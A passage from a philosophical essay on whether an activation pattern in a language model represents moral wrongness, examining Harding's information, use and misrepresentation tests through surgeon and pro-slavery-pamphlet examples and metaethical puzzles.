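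| Justification-based | Wrongness, if the network has beliefs and a way of justifying them that converges on that property. W's activity isn't a justified belief by itself. | Wrongness, if the network's beliefs ultimately rest on moral insight, perhaps through human testimony. The theory needs an account of how anyone has such insight. |
| Borrowed reference | Whatever natural property "wrong" refers to, if the network can inherit reference. Borrowing adds no content of its own. | Wrongness, if the human word already refers to it. Borrowing doesn't explain how the word came to do so. |

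### When would W be mistaken?

If W represents wrongness, it should also be possible for W to misrepresent it. This is one of three criteria that Harding gives, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The other two are that the pattern carries information about the property and that the system uses that information in performing a task.

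Harding proposes tests for whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property, whether the system uses that information, and whether the pattern misrepresents the property. If a probe can predict the property from the activations, they carry information about it. This isn't enough for representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that a system can have high mutual information with something that none of its states represents. To test for use, a researcher removes the information about the property while preserving the information about other properties, and checks whether the output gets worse as expected. To test for misrepresentation, she moves the pattern towards the correct answer. If the output improves as expected, the pattern was mistaken.

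Suppose W is active for the surgeon who cuts open a patient to save her life, and the model gives a 70% probability that the surgeon acted wrongly. When a researcher lowers W and changes nothing else, the probability drops to 5%. By Harding's test, W misrepresented the operation. That seems right, but we could apply the test only because we already knew that the surgeon did nothing wrong.

Some properties are easier to check than moral ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses the example of a network that judges whether two faces have the same expression, which anyone can check by looking at the faces. For moral properties, researchers usually have to treat people's ratings as the correct answers. The test then detects only where W differs from the raters, and it misses any mistake that W shares with them.

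The result also depends on the task. Suppose the network has to continue an old pamphlet that defends slavery, and the next word is "just". W is inactive, and the network gives "just" a probability of 30%. Slavery is wrong, so correcting W means raising it. If this lowers the probability of "just" to 5%, the network's error (−log₂ of the probability it gave the actual word) rises from about 1.7 to 4.3 bits. The output is worse, so by Harding's test W did not misrepresent slavery. If the task had been to say truthfully whether slavery is wrong, raising W might have improved the output, in which case W would have misrepresented slavery.

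Harding deliberately makes representation relative to a task, which is reasonable for explaining how a system performs that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a general theory should avoid this relativity, and also drops misrepresentation as a separate criterion. The relativity is particularly awkward for moral content, because whether slavery is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone asks a network to do. In the pamphlet case, W may instead represent what the author condemns, in which case it was accurate.

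No version of the test can distinguish non-natural wrongness from its natural counterpart, because both properties apply to exactly the same possible acts. A probe for one is therefore also a probe for the other. Harding accepts that when researchers can't control for two properties separately, it may be indeterminate which one a pattern represents.

If Mackie is right that no act is wrong, and W represents wrongness, then W is mistaken whenever it is active, and correcting it would mean keeping it switched off. That would presumably lower the score of a model that researchers grade by its agreement with people's moral judgements, so Harding's test would miss most of these mistakes.
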